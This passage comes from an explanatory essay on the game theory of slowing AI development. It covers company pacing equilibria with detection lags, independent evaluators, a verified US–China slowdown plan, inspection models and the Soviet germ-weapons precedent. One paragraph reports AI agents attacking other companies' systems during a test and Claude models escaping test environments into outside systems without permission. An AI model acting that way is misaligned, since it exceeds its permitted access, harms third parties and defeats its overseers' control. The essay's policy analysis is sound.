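Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4 and b is 0.3. If one company races for a year while its rival stands still, its profit rises by about 49 percent and the rival's falls by about 26 percent. If both race for a year, each earns about 11 percent more. Suppose also that g is 0.5, so safety work can keep up with companies that develop at half speed. The companies discount future profit at a yearly rate r of 0.2, so a dollar of profit a year from now is worth about 82 cents today.

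### When pacing together beats racing together

Suppose that the two companies start level, exactly at the safety threshold, and each earns profit at a rate of 1 a year. If both develop at speed g forever, they stay at the threshold and face no risk. Each company's profit grows at the rate g(a − b). Adding up all its future profit, discounted at r, gives

P = 1/(r − g(a − b)).

If both race, profit grows at the faster rate a − b. But now there is a hazard h, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, and for simplicity it stays the same however far above the threshold the companies go. A hazard of 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster each year. A company may not survive to collect its future profit, so the hazard works like a higher discount rate:

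R = 1/(r + h − (a − b)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the bottom of the first fraction is no larger than the bottom of the second:

r − g(a − b) ≤ r + h − (a − b), which means h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that the companies get by racing together. Pacing is better when the hazard exceeds it.

In the example, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. If the hazard is 0.1, pacing together is worth 6.7 years of today's profit to each company, and racing together is worth 5. If the hazard is 0.02, racing together is worth 8.3, so two companies that care only about profit will accept a 2 percent yearly chance of ruin.

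### Why a company may race anyway

That comparison assumes that both companies make the same choice. A company deciding whether to cheat compares pacing with racing while its rival still holds back. If it cheats, its profit grows at the rate a − gb, because its rival advances only at speed g. With a hazard of 0.1, the four outcomes are as follows, again in years of today's profit.

| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
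|---|---|---|
| **Company paces forever** | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| **Company races forever** | 20 | 5 |

This game has the same structure as the one between Anna and Ben. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both pace themselves (6.7 each) than if they both race (5 each).

Racing past a rival that will pace no matter what stops being profitable only when

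h ≥ (1 − g)a.

This cutoff is higher, 0.2 in the example, because the rival's progress doesn't cancel any of the cheating company's gain from its extra speed. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two cutoffs divide the possible outcomes into three regions.

| Hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.20 | Either pacing or racing |
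| Above (1 − g)a | Above 0.20 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

When the hazard is low, a company that races gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. That is worth more than pacing, so no promise to pace will hold.

Between the cutoffs, the rival's response keeps a company from cheating. If the rival can see the cheating and starts racing at once, the cheater gets about 5 instead of the 20 in the table, less than the 6.7 it would get from pacing. A threat to race forever after any breach, which economists call a grim trigger, is enough to keep both companies pacing. The threat is believable here because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

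For the same reason, two companies that each expect the other to race will keep racing. In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, with the hazard between the cutoffs, the leading company slows down until its rival catches up and then starts racing again, while the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. Slowing down first therefore leaves a company worse off unless its rival slows down in response.

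Above the upper cutoff, a company that is ahead gains by slowing to the safe speed for a while, even if its rival always races. This works because the leader alone determines the risk while it is ahead. Two companies that are tied can't reduce the danger as easily, because if one slows down, the other keeps racing above the threshold.

In this model, pacing also means that the leader pauses or moves only as fast as safety allows, while a company that is behind races until it catches up. This would answer the complaint that pacing protects whoever is ahead, but the leader would have to give up its lead, and none of the proposals so far calls for that. In his September essay, Amodei hopes for a slowdown that doesn't sacrifice commercial advantage.

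An agreement can also come too late. If the companies are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues in the meantime. In the example with a hazard of 0.1, two evenly matched companies will wait if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they both do better by continuing to race.

### Progress that rivals can't see

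In the analysis so far, each company can see exactly how capable its rival is. In reality, companies develop and use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag L between when a company makes progress and when it deploys the result. The progress earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only at deployment.

Suppose one company starts racing in secret. Its rival notices after time L, when the first of the faster-built models comes out, and begins to race too. But the rival's faster progress takes another L to reach the market. Until then, the cheat's products improve faster than the rival's, which were developed at the slow pace. After that, both companies advance at full speed, and the cheat has a permanent lead of L(1 − g).

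In the example, a one-year detection lag gives the cheating company a lead of half a unit. Once both companies are racing, that lead makes the cheating company's profit about 16 percent higher than if they were level. The simple detection-lag calculation for Anna and Ben showed the same weakness when Anna could keep some of her advantage after Ben found out.

With a constant hazard, the value of cheating, counted from the first deployment, works out as

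B(L) = (1 − e^(−mL))/m + e^(−mL)/n,

where m = r + h − a + gb and n = r + h − a + b. When the lag is zero, this equals the value of joint racing. As the lag grows, it approaches the value of racing past a rival that never responds. With a hazard of 0.1, it becomes

B(L) = 20 − 15e^(−0.05L).

With a lag of one year, cheating is worth 5.7, less than the 6.7 from pacing. With a lag of three years, cheating is worth 7.1. The two are equal at a lag of about 2.4 years, so pacing can hold only if the lag is shorter than that.

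| Yearly hazard h | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | None, because racing pays even without a lag |
| 0.06 | 5 months |
| 0.08 | 16 months |
| 0.10 | 28 months |
| 0.15 | 5.9 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any length |

Fudenberg and Koh prove this pattern in general. Below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness makes joint pacing stable. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold even under secrecy, because racing would be a mistake even if the rival never found out. Between the two, pacing can hold only if the lag is short enough. (If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, this last result also requires its highest value to stay below the upper cutoff.) Joint racing remains possible at every lag, so a short lag allows an agreement to last but doesn't ensure that the companies reach one.

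The months in the table depend on invented rates, so they aren't forecasts. If profit growth, discounting and danger all ran four times as fast, 28 months would shrink to seven. The table does show how sensitive the answer is to risk. Two companies that put the hazard at 0.06 need to see each other's progress within five months, but at 0.15 they could wait almost six years.

### Competing for first place

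If b is close to a, capability is nearly a pure positional good, because a company's profit depends almost entirely on how far ahead of its rival it is. Suppose b is 0.39 instead of 0.3, with a still at 0.4. If both companies race for a year, each gains only about 1 percent in profit. The lower cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so even a hazard of half a percent a year makes pacing together better than racing together.

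The upper cutoff doesn't depend on b, so a company can still gain by racing past a restrained rival at any hazard below 0.2. Companies that compete for rank therefore get very little from a race they all join, but they have just as much reason to break away from an agreement if nobody can see them. At a hazard of 0.01, they would prefer to pace, but they could do so only if the lag were about seven weeks or less. At a hazard of 0.1, they could tolerate a lag of nearly three years.

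This result is more hopeful than the one for whole groups of neighbours, where a lone cheat left the total unchanged. Here, both companies know that racing for rank destroys value for everyone because it adds danger. But the range of risk in which racing can persist even though both companies would prefer to pace themselves also becomes as wide as it can be, from almost zero up to 0.2. Two companies could run a serious risk of disaster for years, for a ranking that never changes, because each expects the other to keep racing.

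### What the model leaves out

The real race has more than two companies. Five of the accord's six signatories develop leading models, and other developers haven't signed it. In the model, the most capable company sets the risk for everyone, so a single outsider that races past the threshold removes the main benefit of the others' restraint. The others would then have to choose between racing after it and falling behind without becoming any safer. Having more companies also makes it harder to tell who is responding to whom. If one company speeds up because it suspects a rival of cheating, a third may mistake it for the original cheat.

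Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China, but states can threaten each other with more than faster research.

The assumption that safety progresses at a fixed speed is harder to defend. Companies can spend more on safety research and share the results, and Amodei's case for slowing down now rests on the idea that today's models are good material for studying how AI goes wrong. If so, g depends partly on what the companies do and on how capable their models already are. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs to 0.02 and 0.08, so a hazard of 0.1 is then high enough to sustain pacing at any lag. A company that publishes its safety research makes its rivals' products safer and also makes cheating less attractive to them.

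Nobody can see the safety threshold either, so two companies may agree to stay below it but disagree about where it is. The one that places it higher will develop faster and sincerely deny that it is cheating.

Profit is also the only motive in the model. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would find it easier to pace themselves if they cared about the harm a disaster would do to other people. Some employees of these companies do care. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September after accusing them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But moral motives can also make pacing harder. Amodei believes that if careful companies don't build the technology, authoritarian states may get it first. Someone who thinks their lead makes the world safer will be more reluctant to give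 it up than someone who only wants money.

Recent incidents suggest that a hidden model can do harm before its developer deploys it, contrary to what this analysis assumes. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during a test, and Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into outside systems without permission. A hidden model can also help its developer build the next one, so the secret lead may grow faster than L(1 − g). An early accident might help the agreement by exposing a cheat sooner, but accidents are a poor way to detect cheating.

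### Letting evaluators in

Public tests are less informative because AI companies have more capable models than the ones they release. Even a perfect test of a released model would measure the capabilities its developer had some time earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research and found that these skills were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

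Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy. If somebody trustworthy reports on a company's internal progress, its rivals don't have to wait for the next release to learn about it, which shortens L. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now does this kind of work at Anthropic.

An early report shows how hard this is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

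That reason is fair, and it points to a problem that doesn't arise in the model, where a rival learns how capable a company is without learning how it got there. A real report on why an AI system is so good may tell competitors how to build one. If Anthropic published everything, it might speed up the race it wants to slow.

A pacing agreement may not need the details, because rivals mainly have to know whether a company has crossed an agreed limit, and an evaluator could tell them that without explaining the company's methods. METR published its assessment of October on 5 November, so a monthly verdict seems feasible, and a lag of a few weeks is short by the standards of the example. But rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing most of the evidence, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If companies respond to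 a mistaken verdict by racing forever, a false alarm does as much damage as a real breach. They would need a milder response, such as a second inspection, before giving up the agreement.

METR's work at Anthropic has started to build a way to check whether AI companies keep to a common speed limit, though there is no such limit to enforce yet.

### Choosing what to limit

A speed limit on AI also needs a measure of progress. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Researchers often convert it into perplexity by raising e to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is on average as unsure about what comes next as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely options.

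Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Companies behave similarly in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, with a safety threshold in place of the milestones.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, the kind of data that AI companies rarely share. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

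Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes monitoring the research process itself, using three measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents that do it, and how the company divides its computing power. These bear more directly on Amodei's fear that AI will take over its own development. They are also harder to compare between companies, which may organise their research differently and disagree about what counts as work done by an AI. Combining measures would probably be safer than relying on one, since a company that looks slow on one measure may be moving quickly on another. The companies would still have to agree on how to weight the measures, and each company will prefer the one that makes its own progress look modest.

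### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to hold back their products usually get into legal trouble, and for good reason. The grim trigger that sustains pacing also sustains price-fixing. In both, each company restrains itself because the others would punish it for competing. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out customers, so it can show that two companies would profit from a slower race, but not whether the public gains more in safety than it loses in better medicine or cheaper software.

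American antitrust law generally lets companies make similar decisions independently but restricts agreements between them, so much may depend on whether the September endorsements were separate opinions or a joint plan. They came quickly, which could look suspicious, but they are so vague that it is hard to say what the companies would have agreed to do.

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September. Sharing a way to stop AI agents from breaking into other people's computers is very different from agreeing to release weaker models, but a company's lawyers may worry about both. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages safety collaboration, and that policymakers could protect such work more clearly.

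Amodei accepts that some of the coordination most useful for pacing is legally difficult and will need government support. Clearer guidance from regulators may be enough for shared safety research and common methods of measurement.

Pachocki's limits might carry less legal risk if each company adopted them on its own. But in the model, separate promises are fragile because, between the two cutoffs, a company paces itself because it expects its rivals to do the same and to respond if it doesn't. Companies can't easily form those expectations without discussing them. A law that set the same limit for every developer would make a private agreement unnecessary. It would also bind companies that never endorsed a slowdown, though only within the country that passed it.

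## A verified slowdown between the United States and China

An American speed limit wouldn't slow developers in China, and opponents of regulation often argue that China would then take the lead. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed answer to this argument. *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, describes year by year how the United States and China could slow AI development together, even if each expects the other to cheat whenever it can. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wants the change to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

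### From chips to special zones

Plan A starts with hardware, because training a leading AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design these chips, and few factories make them. The two governments would tell these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they did.

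The governments would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and the governments should be able to trace many of the others through sales records. The group estimates that the governments would find about 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

Both countries would move those chips into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could install equipment that shows what the chips are doing. The equipment would take a year or two to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast and summarised his case, put the initial hardware at a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent on the cost of each new data centre. Several independent checks would be safer than one, because a cheat would have to fool all of them. For example, security features inside the chips and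 devices on the cables between them could both monitor the same work.

Once each country can monitor the other's computing, they agree on a limit to how capable an AI may be. From the early 2030s they raise the limit together, at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba continue to train and sell models below it. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit at roughly the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

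Companies must also publish their research, including how they train their models, though customers' conversations can stay private. Kokotajlo hopes this will speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and let the public see what values a company is giving its AIs. Publication should also weaken the motive to race, because a company that finds a better method can't keep it secret.

Other countries join by accepting the rules. In return they get access to the AIs, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth. The last part of the plan is meant to prevent a second race, in industry. If the American and Chinese economies started out equal, and one grew by 150 percent a year and the other by 100 percent, the first would be more than nine times as large after ten years. The countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them can monitor.

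Life would still change quickly under this slowdown. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, with a citizens' dividend supporting everyone else. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Plan A is a slow, shared transition that gives safety research time to keep up. Someone who wants ordinary life to survive, like the LessWrong commenter in 2023, would get little of what they want.

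### What a country could do with hidden chips

The 98.5 percent figure is closer to a worst case than to a best guess. A supplement to the scenario, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal. It gives an 80 percent chance that such an effort would get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without leaving the United States clear evidence of a violation. This would be a larger share of China's own computing power. If China had a tenth of the world's total, a hidden 1 percent of that total would be a tenth of China's.

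A reader of the scenario asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what looked like the last year of work. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the covert project would have too few chips. In that branch of the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, while the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research. The covert project therefore has about 1/200 as much computing power as the world uses for AI research.

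How much this slows the project depends on how much chips matter. Suppose that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. With 200 times less computing power, research runs about 14 times slower, so a year's work takes about 14 years. But another estimate from the group, in the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, compares the hidden project with the leading companies before the deal, which had about 30 times as much computing power. At that ratio, a year's work takes only about five and a half years. The group's more detailed model gives more than a decade, but these rough calculations show how much the answer depends on the comparison used. The group's members say that their own intuitions about covert projects differed and that they are still very uncertain.

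### The authors' odds

Several probabilities for Plan A are in circulation, and they answer different questions.

| Question | The authors' estimate |
|---|---|
| Will governments adopt Plan A or something like it? | 5–20% |
| If they do, will the deal dissolve or badly degrade before 2040? | About 50% |
| Will a covert project reach top-expert level undetected before 2040? | About 10% |
| Will there be a total catastrophe even under Plan A? | About 15% |

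Only the first row gives the odds of adoption. That estimate comes from Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview recorded in late July 2026. It isn't fixed, since Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how likely adoption is. If about half of such deals fail, the chance that governments adopt one and keep it until 2040 is between 2.5 and 10 percent. Kokotajlo compares even a successful Plan A to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but thinks every alternative is worse.

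The deal depends heavily on whether China would want it. The proposal predicts that it would, because an enforced tie is better than losing. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the American lead in AI is perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. Chinese leaders may not believe that eight months will decide anything. A reply defending the proposal concedes that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but notes that the United States would have more reason to sign if China did catch up. Mowshowitz reports another worry, that China might accept equality but never a deal that fixed an American lead in place. He thinks an agreement would be hard to find, but adds that many peace treaties looked impossible before they were signed.

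### Better algorithms could make hidden chips enough

Plan A restricts chips but publishes ideas, so a covert project can read everybody else's research. If researchers discovered a much more efficient way to train AI, half a million hidden chips might be enough for such a project. Plan A would therefore have regulators hold back work on new algorithms and get most progress from adding chips, which gives a covert project nothing to copy. It also predicts that companies will invest less in discoveries they have to give away.

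That last expectation looks weak. Researchers like to publish, and a company required to let them publish may find it easier to hire the best. According to a commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion, one member of the group accepted this on a podcast and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

Another commenter wanted to go further and punish researchers who pass on dangerous techniques. Kokotajlo's side objected that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A second reply argued that if only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could run a superintelligence without the other finding out. Secrecy would keep the method from criminals and small states, but the two governments would be as tempted to cheat as before.

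Alexander accepts that the problem gets worse with time. Once a university could train a dangerous AI on its own machines, no country could be sure that its rival wasn't doing so. This is one reason the plan has to finish its work within a decade or two. It is probably also the plan's most serious weakness, because inspectors can't track the ideas that would make such training possible.

### Chips are easier to check than conduct

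Even if both countries declare every chip, someone still has to decide what the chips may be used for. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on an AI that learns on the job. American regulators think this is dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The critical essay objects that a deal without a procedure for settling disputes is incomplete, and that governments would hesitate to sign it. The authors' side replied that they had debated adding more structure and would welcome a better design, but that openness plus a credible threat already improves on the present.

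Slow, understaffed regulators could also undo the plan, even if nobody hides anything. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined an Indian company whose new training method makes its AI subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees and many other complaints to handle, so by the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The method stays in use because nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better chatbot. The commenter expected the countries most willing to bend the rules to gain an advantage.

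Even if every chip were in an inspected building, a country could cheat by approving its own companies' doubtful safety claims. Under Plan A, foreign companies and independent researchers can also read the evidence, which is an advantage over the anti-doping system that trusted a laboratory in Moscow. But a country could defend a questionable judgement much more easily than a secret data centre.

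The inspection equipment could also be used for surveillance. If nearly all business and politics runs through AI, the essay argues, a government that can monitor AI use can watch almost everything. Plan A promises privacy for some users, but a government could break that promise and keep monitoring. Plan A's side replied that surveillance would be worse in a race, with fewer companies and less public scrutiny, and that the plan would still work with much more private use. This reply is reasonable if the alternative is a race, but less so if it is a complete shutdown of AI development.

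### If the deal collapses

Plan A gives the deal about even odds of lasting, so the consequences of a collapse matter. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that a collapse could leave the world worse off than if nobody had signed. He points out that chips keep accumulating during the deal, as do techniques that researchers have published and regulators have banned, and that a defector could use all of these almost at once. More countries and companies would also be able to do so. Davidson adds that someone who already expects a race to end in extinction loses little by making it faster, but someone who puts the present danger at 10 percent could lose a lot.

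The plan proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side keeps the ability to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. If they return to racing, they would then start from roughly where they left off. The model is nuclear deterrence, but radar can detect missiles in flight, while the critical essay's author points out in a later comment that the signal of an AI breach might be a panel of experts who disagree with one another. A country might also destroy its rival's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as its own economy depending less on the chips.

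Other critics would prefer to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, since governments can find and control these factories. One commenter guessed that it would then take 10 to 20 years to get back to leading AI systems if the deal failed. The AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else also has powerful AI, but might give it a large one in a world that had destroyed its computers. The secretly enhanced neighbour likewise benefits from living among people who go slowly.

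The commenter thought neither government would try this, because both would be afraid of AI. Someone else replied that fear only affects where countries set the ceiling. More fearful countries would agree on a lower ceiling, but each would still gain by secretly going a little above it. That seems right for a government that cares only about power, although governments sometimes keep promises for other reasons.

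### A game with inspectors

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long a pause between two such governments could last. Gan considers a leader and a follower six months behind. Both have agreed to stop making their AI more capable, but each can secretly break the agreement.

In his example, a country values its survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4. If neither country breaks away from the other, they share control equally. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. The payoffs are then:

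- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- a country advances alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- a country pauses while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without inspectors, the countries are in the same position as Anna and Ben, so both advance and end up with 1.0. These values are illustrative, and Gan says the first two are not based on evidence.

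The same formulas show when self-interest alone would favour a pause. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if one country advances alone. Breaking the agreement stops paying once

(1 − p) × 5 − 0.8 ≤ 2.5, which means p ≥ 0.34.

If a government believed that its own secret project had at least a 34 percent chance of destroying everything, it would keep the agreement without inspectors, as long as it expected its rival to do the same. If it expected the rival to race, it would race too. Below 34 percent, the two governments need some way to detect cheating.

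If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, the other country resumes development and the cheater gets 1.0. Compared with keeping the agreement, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses 1.5 if it is caught. By the same rule as for Anna, inspectors must therefore catch cheating in time at least 0.7/2.2 of the time, or about 32 percent. That may be enough to deter a calculating government, but at that rate a government that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of escaping detection.

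They also have to succeed before the cheat catches up with the paused leader. In Gan's example, catching up takes the follower 12 months at first, although it is only six months behind. About 81 percent of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and less is left to pick up as it gets closer.

As with companies, the first defector also gains less when the detection lag is shorter. If the leader discovers the breach after three months and restarts immediately, the follower is still behind, but if discovery takes 13 months, the follower is already ahead. Gan notes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in their 2025 work on cooperation and deterrence, warned that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary, and his own model gives a date for when deterrence would end.

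### Why inspection gets harder as chips accumulate

Companies keep installing chips during the pause, and in Gan's example the total doubles every six months. A country that starts to cheat two years into the pause begins with the same AI as on the first day but far more computing power, so it catches up sooner. Inspectors have less time to find it and must search harder. If they make m findings a month on average when there is something to find, their chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching the required 32 percent takes

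m ≥ 0.383/w.

Each country pays 27m for inspections. It gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection | What each country has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

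Racing is worth 1.0, so the countries stop being willing to pay just before the end of the nineteenth month. At that point, neither has cheated and the visible gap between them hasn't changed. Plan A's pause at the level of top experts is supposed to last five years.

The limit on how long the agreement can hold depends heavily on the assumptions. If inspection costs half as much, the limit rises to almost 32 months, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. If computing power doubles every three months, the limit falls to about 11 months. If the two countries also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it, the pause becomes safer and therefore worth more to both, which extends the limit to about 25 months.

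Cheating is harder to deter when the rivals have similar computing power. If the follower has as much as the leader, it makes up a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection. This is a problem for Plan A, which deliberately lets other countries catch up so that no one company or government holds all the power. Sharing the technology may make the deal fairer and easier to sign, but also harder to police.

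More danger doesn't always help the agreement hold, either. Gan also tries the risks from his simulation of the scenario, in which an immediate race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader who discovers a breach would rather stay paused than respond, and the follower knows it. The leader's threat to respond becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. At the original cost of inspection, the agreement can then hold from about month 6 to month 10.

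But Gan's cheat advances with its normal research programme, whereas a cheat under Plan A would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. It would need much longer to catch up with so little computing power, so the limit would come later. Destroying the new data centres after a breach would also remove the chips that bring the limit closer. Gan's dates therefore apply more directly to a pause in which countries watch each other's research but leave the chips where they are. The problem Gan describes would return if Plan A's count of the chips were badly wrong, or if the threat to destroy data centres no longer deterred cheating.

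The model also leaves out false alarms, which could break a sound agreement, and repeated renewals, which could strengthen one. It includes the cost of inspection but not the risk that inspectors learn military secrets. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, think this risk is why arms control is so rare.

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Soviet Union showed how much a state can do under a ban that nobody inspects. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. It set up no inspectorate, but a government that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

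The Soviet Union was among the first to sign, but it then expanded its work on the weapons it had promised not to have. Within about two years it had created a new organisation for this work, called Biopreparat. The programme operated at dozens of sites, and Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated that it employed about 60,000 people at its height.

The first strong public clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the argument continued for more than a decade. American intelligence agencies suspected that a programme existed but did not know how large it was.

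In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described his work. That was more than 14 years after the treaty came into force. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty.

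Sixty people knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, and his secret lasted a little over two years. About 60,000 people worked on Soviet germ weapons without an early leak, so a large workforce doesn't guarantee one when a police state can punish anyone who talks. If insiders expose a programme like this once every 14 years on average, the chance that they do so within a 12-month window is about 7 percent by Gan's formula, far below the 32 percent that deterrence requires.

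Without inspections, the Soviet scientists couldn't tell that the Americans were keeping the treaty, either. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but Alibek and his colleagues assumed that it had continued in secret, and he spent much of his career helping to match it. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991.

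An AI project is easier to find than a germ weapons laboratory, at least for now. A laboratory can fit into an ordinary building and use much of the same equipment as a vaccine factory, while the largest AI data centres need their own power stations. If better algorithms reduced the number of chips a secret AI project needed, finding it would become more like the Soviet case, and inspectors would depend more on insiders like Pasechnik. Kokotajlo's nearer-term proposals include protection for whistleblowers, and his group hopes that by 2040 better technology, including reliable lie detectors, will make an AI project almost impossible to hide.

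After Pasechnik's defection, British and American experts visited several Soviet sites in 1991, and in 1992 the three governments agreed on further visits. The visits stopped within a few years, and the experts never got into Russia's main military laboratories. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention itself, but it still has no inspectors. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and could expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

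## Separate societies for different speeds

Plan A asks rival governments to accept one speed for the whole world. The LessWrong commenter who imagined somebody secretly asking an AI for 20 IQ points suggested something less demanding: humanity might split into bubbles according to how fast people wanted to go, with AI guarding the boundaries so that faster bubbles couldn't interfere with slower ones. Each agreement would then have to satisfy only people who already wanted roughly the same pace.

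Other people in the thread had similar hopes. One asked whether the future would be less distressing if superintelligent AIs left the existing civilisation alone and built a new one in Antarctica or in space, which anyone could join. Another had a friend who suggested that AI could work elsewhere while people carried on with mostly normal lives. This commenter could almost accept that, but still feared that everyone would change quickly and strangely. A sceptic compared a community that bans AI to a country that renounces firearms, and wrote that no such countries exist because countries with firearms took them over.

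### Smaller ponds

Frank's 1985 book *Choosing the Right Pond* helps to explain why bubbles might work. People compare themselves mainly with those around them, so they can raise their rank by changing company. If the fastest tenth of a town moves away, the people who stay lose their most painful comparisons, even if the leavers then get much further ahead. But those comparisons would continue if the people who stayed spent their evenings watching videos of faster people.

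Frank also points out that every group has somebody at the bottom, who could leave for a group of equals, so the people at the top have to give that person a reason to stay. He thinks pay within a firm varies less than productivity because the best workers accept less than they produce in return for high rank, while the least productive get more than they produce for putting up with low rank. A slow society that lets people leave would have a similar reason to treat its least able members well.

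Bubbles also offer would-be cheats an honest alternative. In the game between Anna and Ben, an honest life was worth 10 points, undetected cheating 15 and exposure 6, so a single inspection had to succeed about 56 percent of the time to deter cheating. Suppose Anna can also move to a faster society, where her life would be worth 12. If the inspection succeeds with probability p, cheating is worth 15 − 9p, which is less than 12 when p is above one third. A much weaker inspection is then enough to deter her from cheating in the slow society, although she leaves it.

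### How the Amish choose a pace

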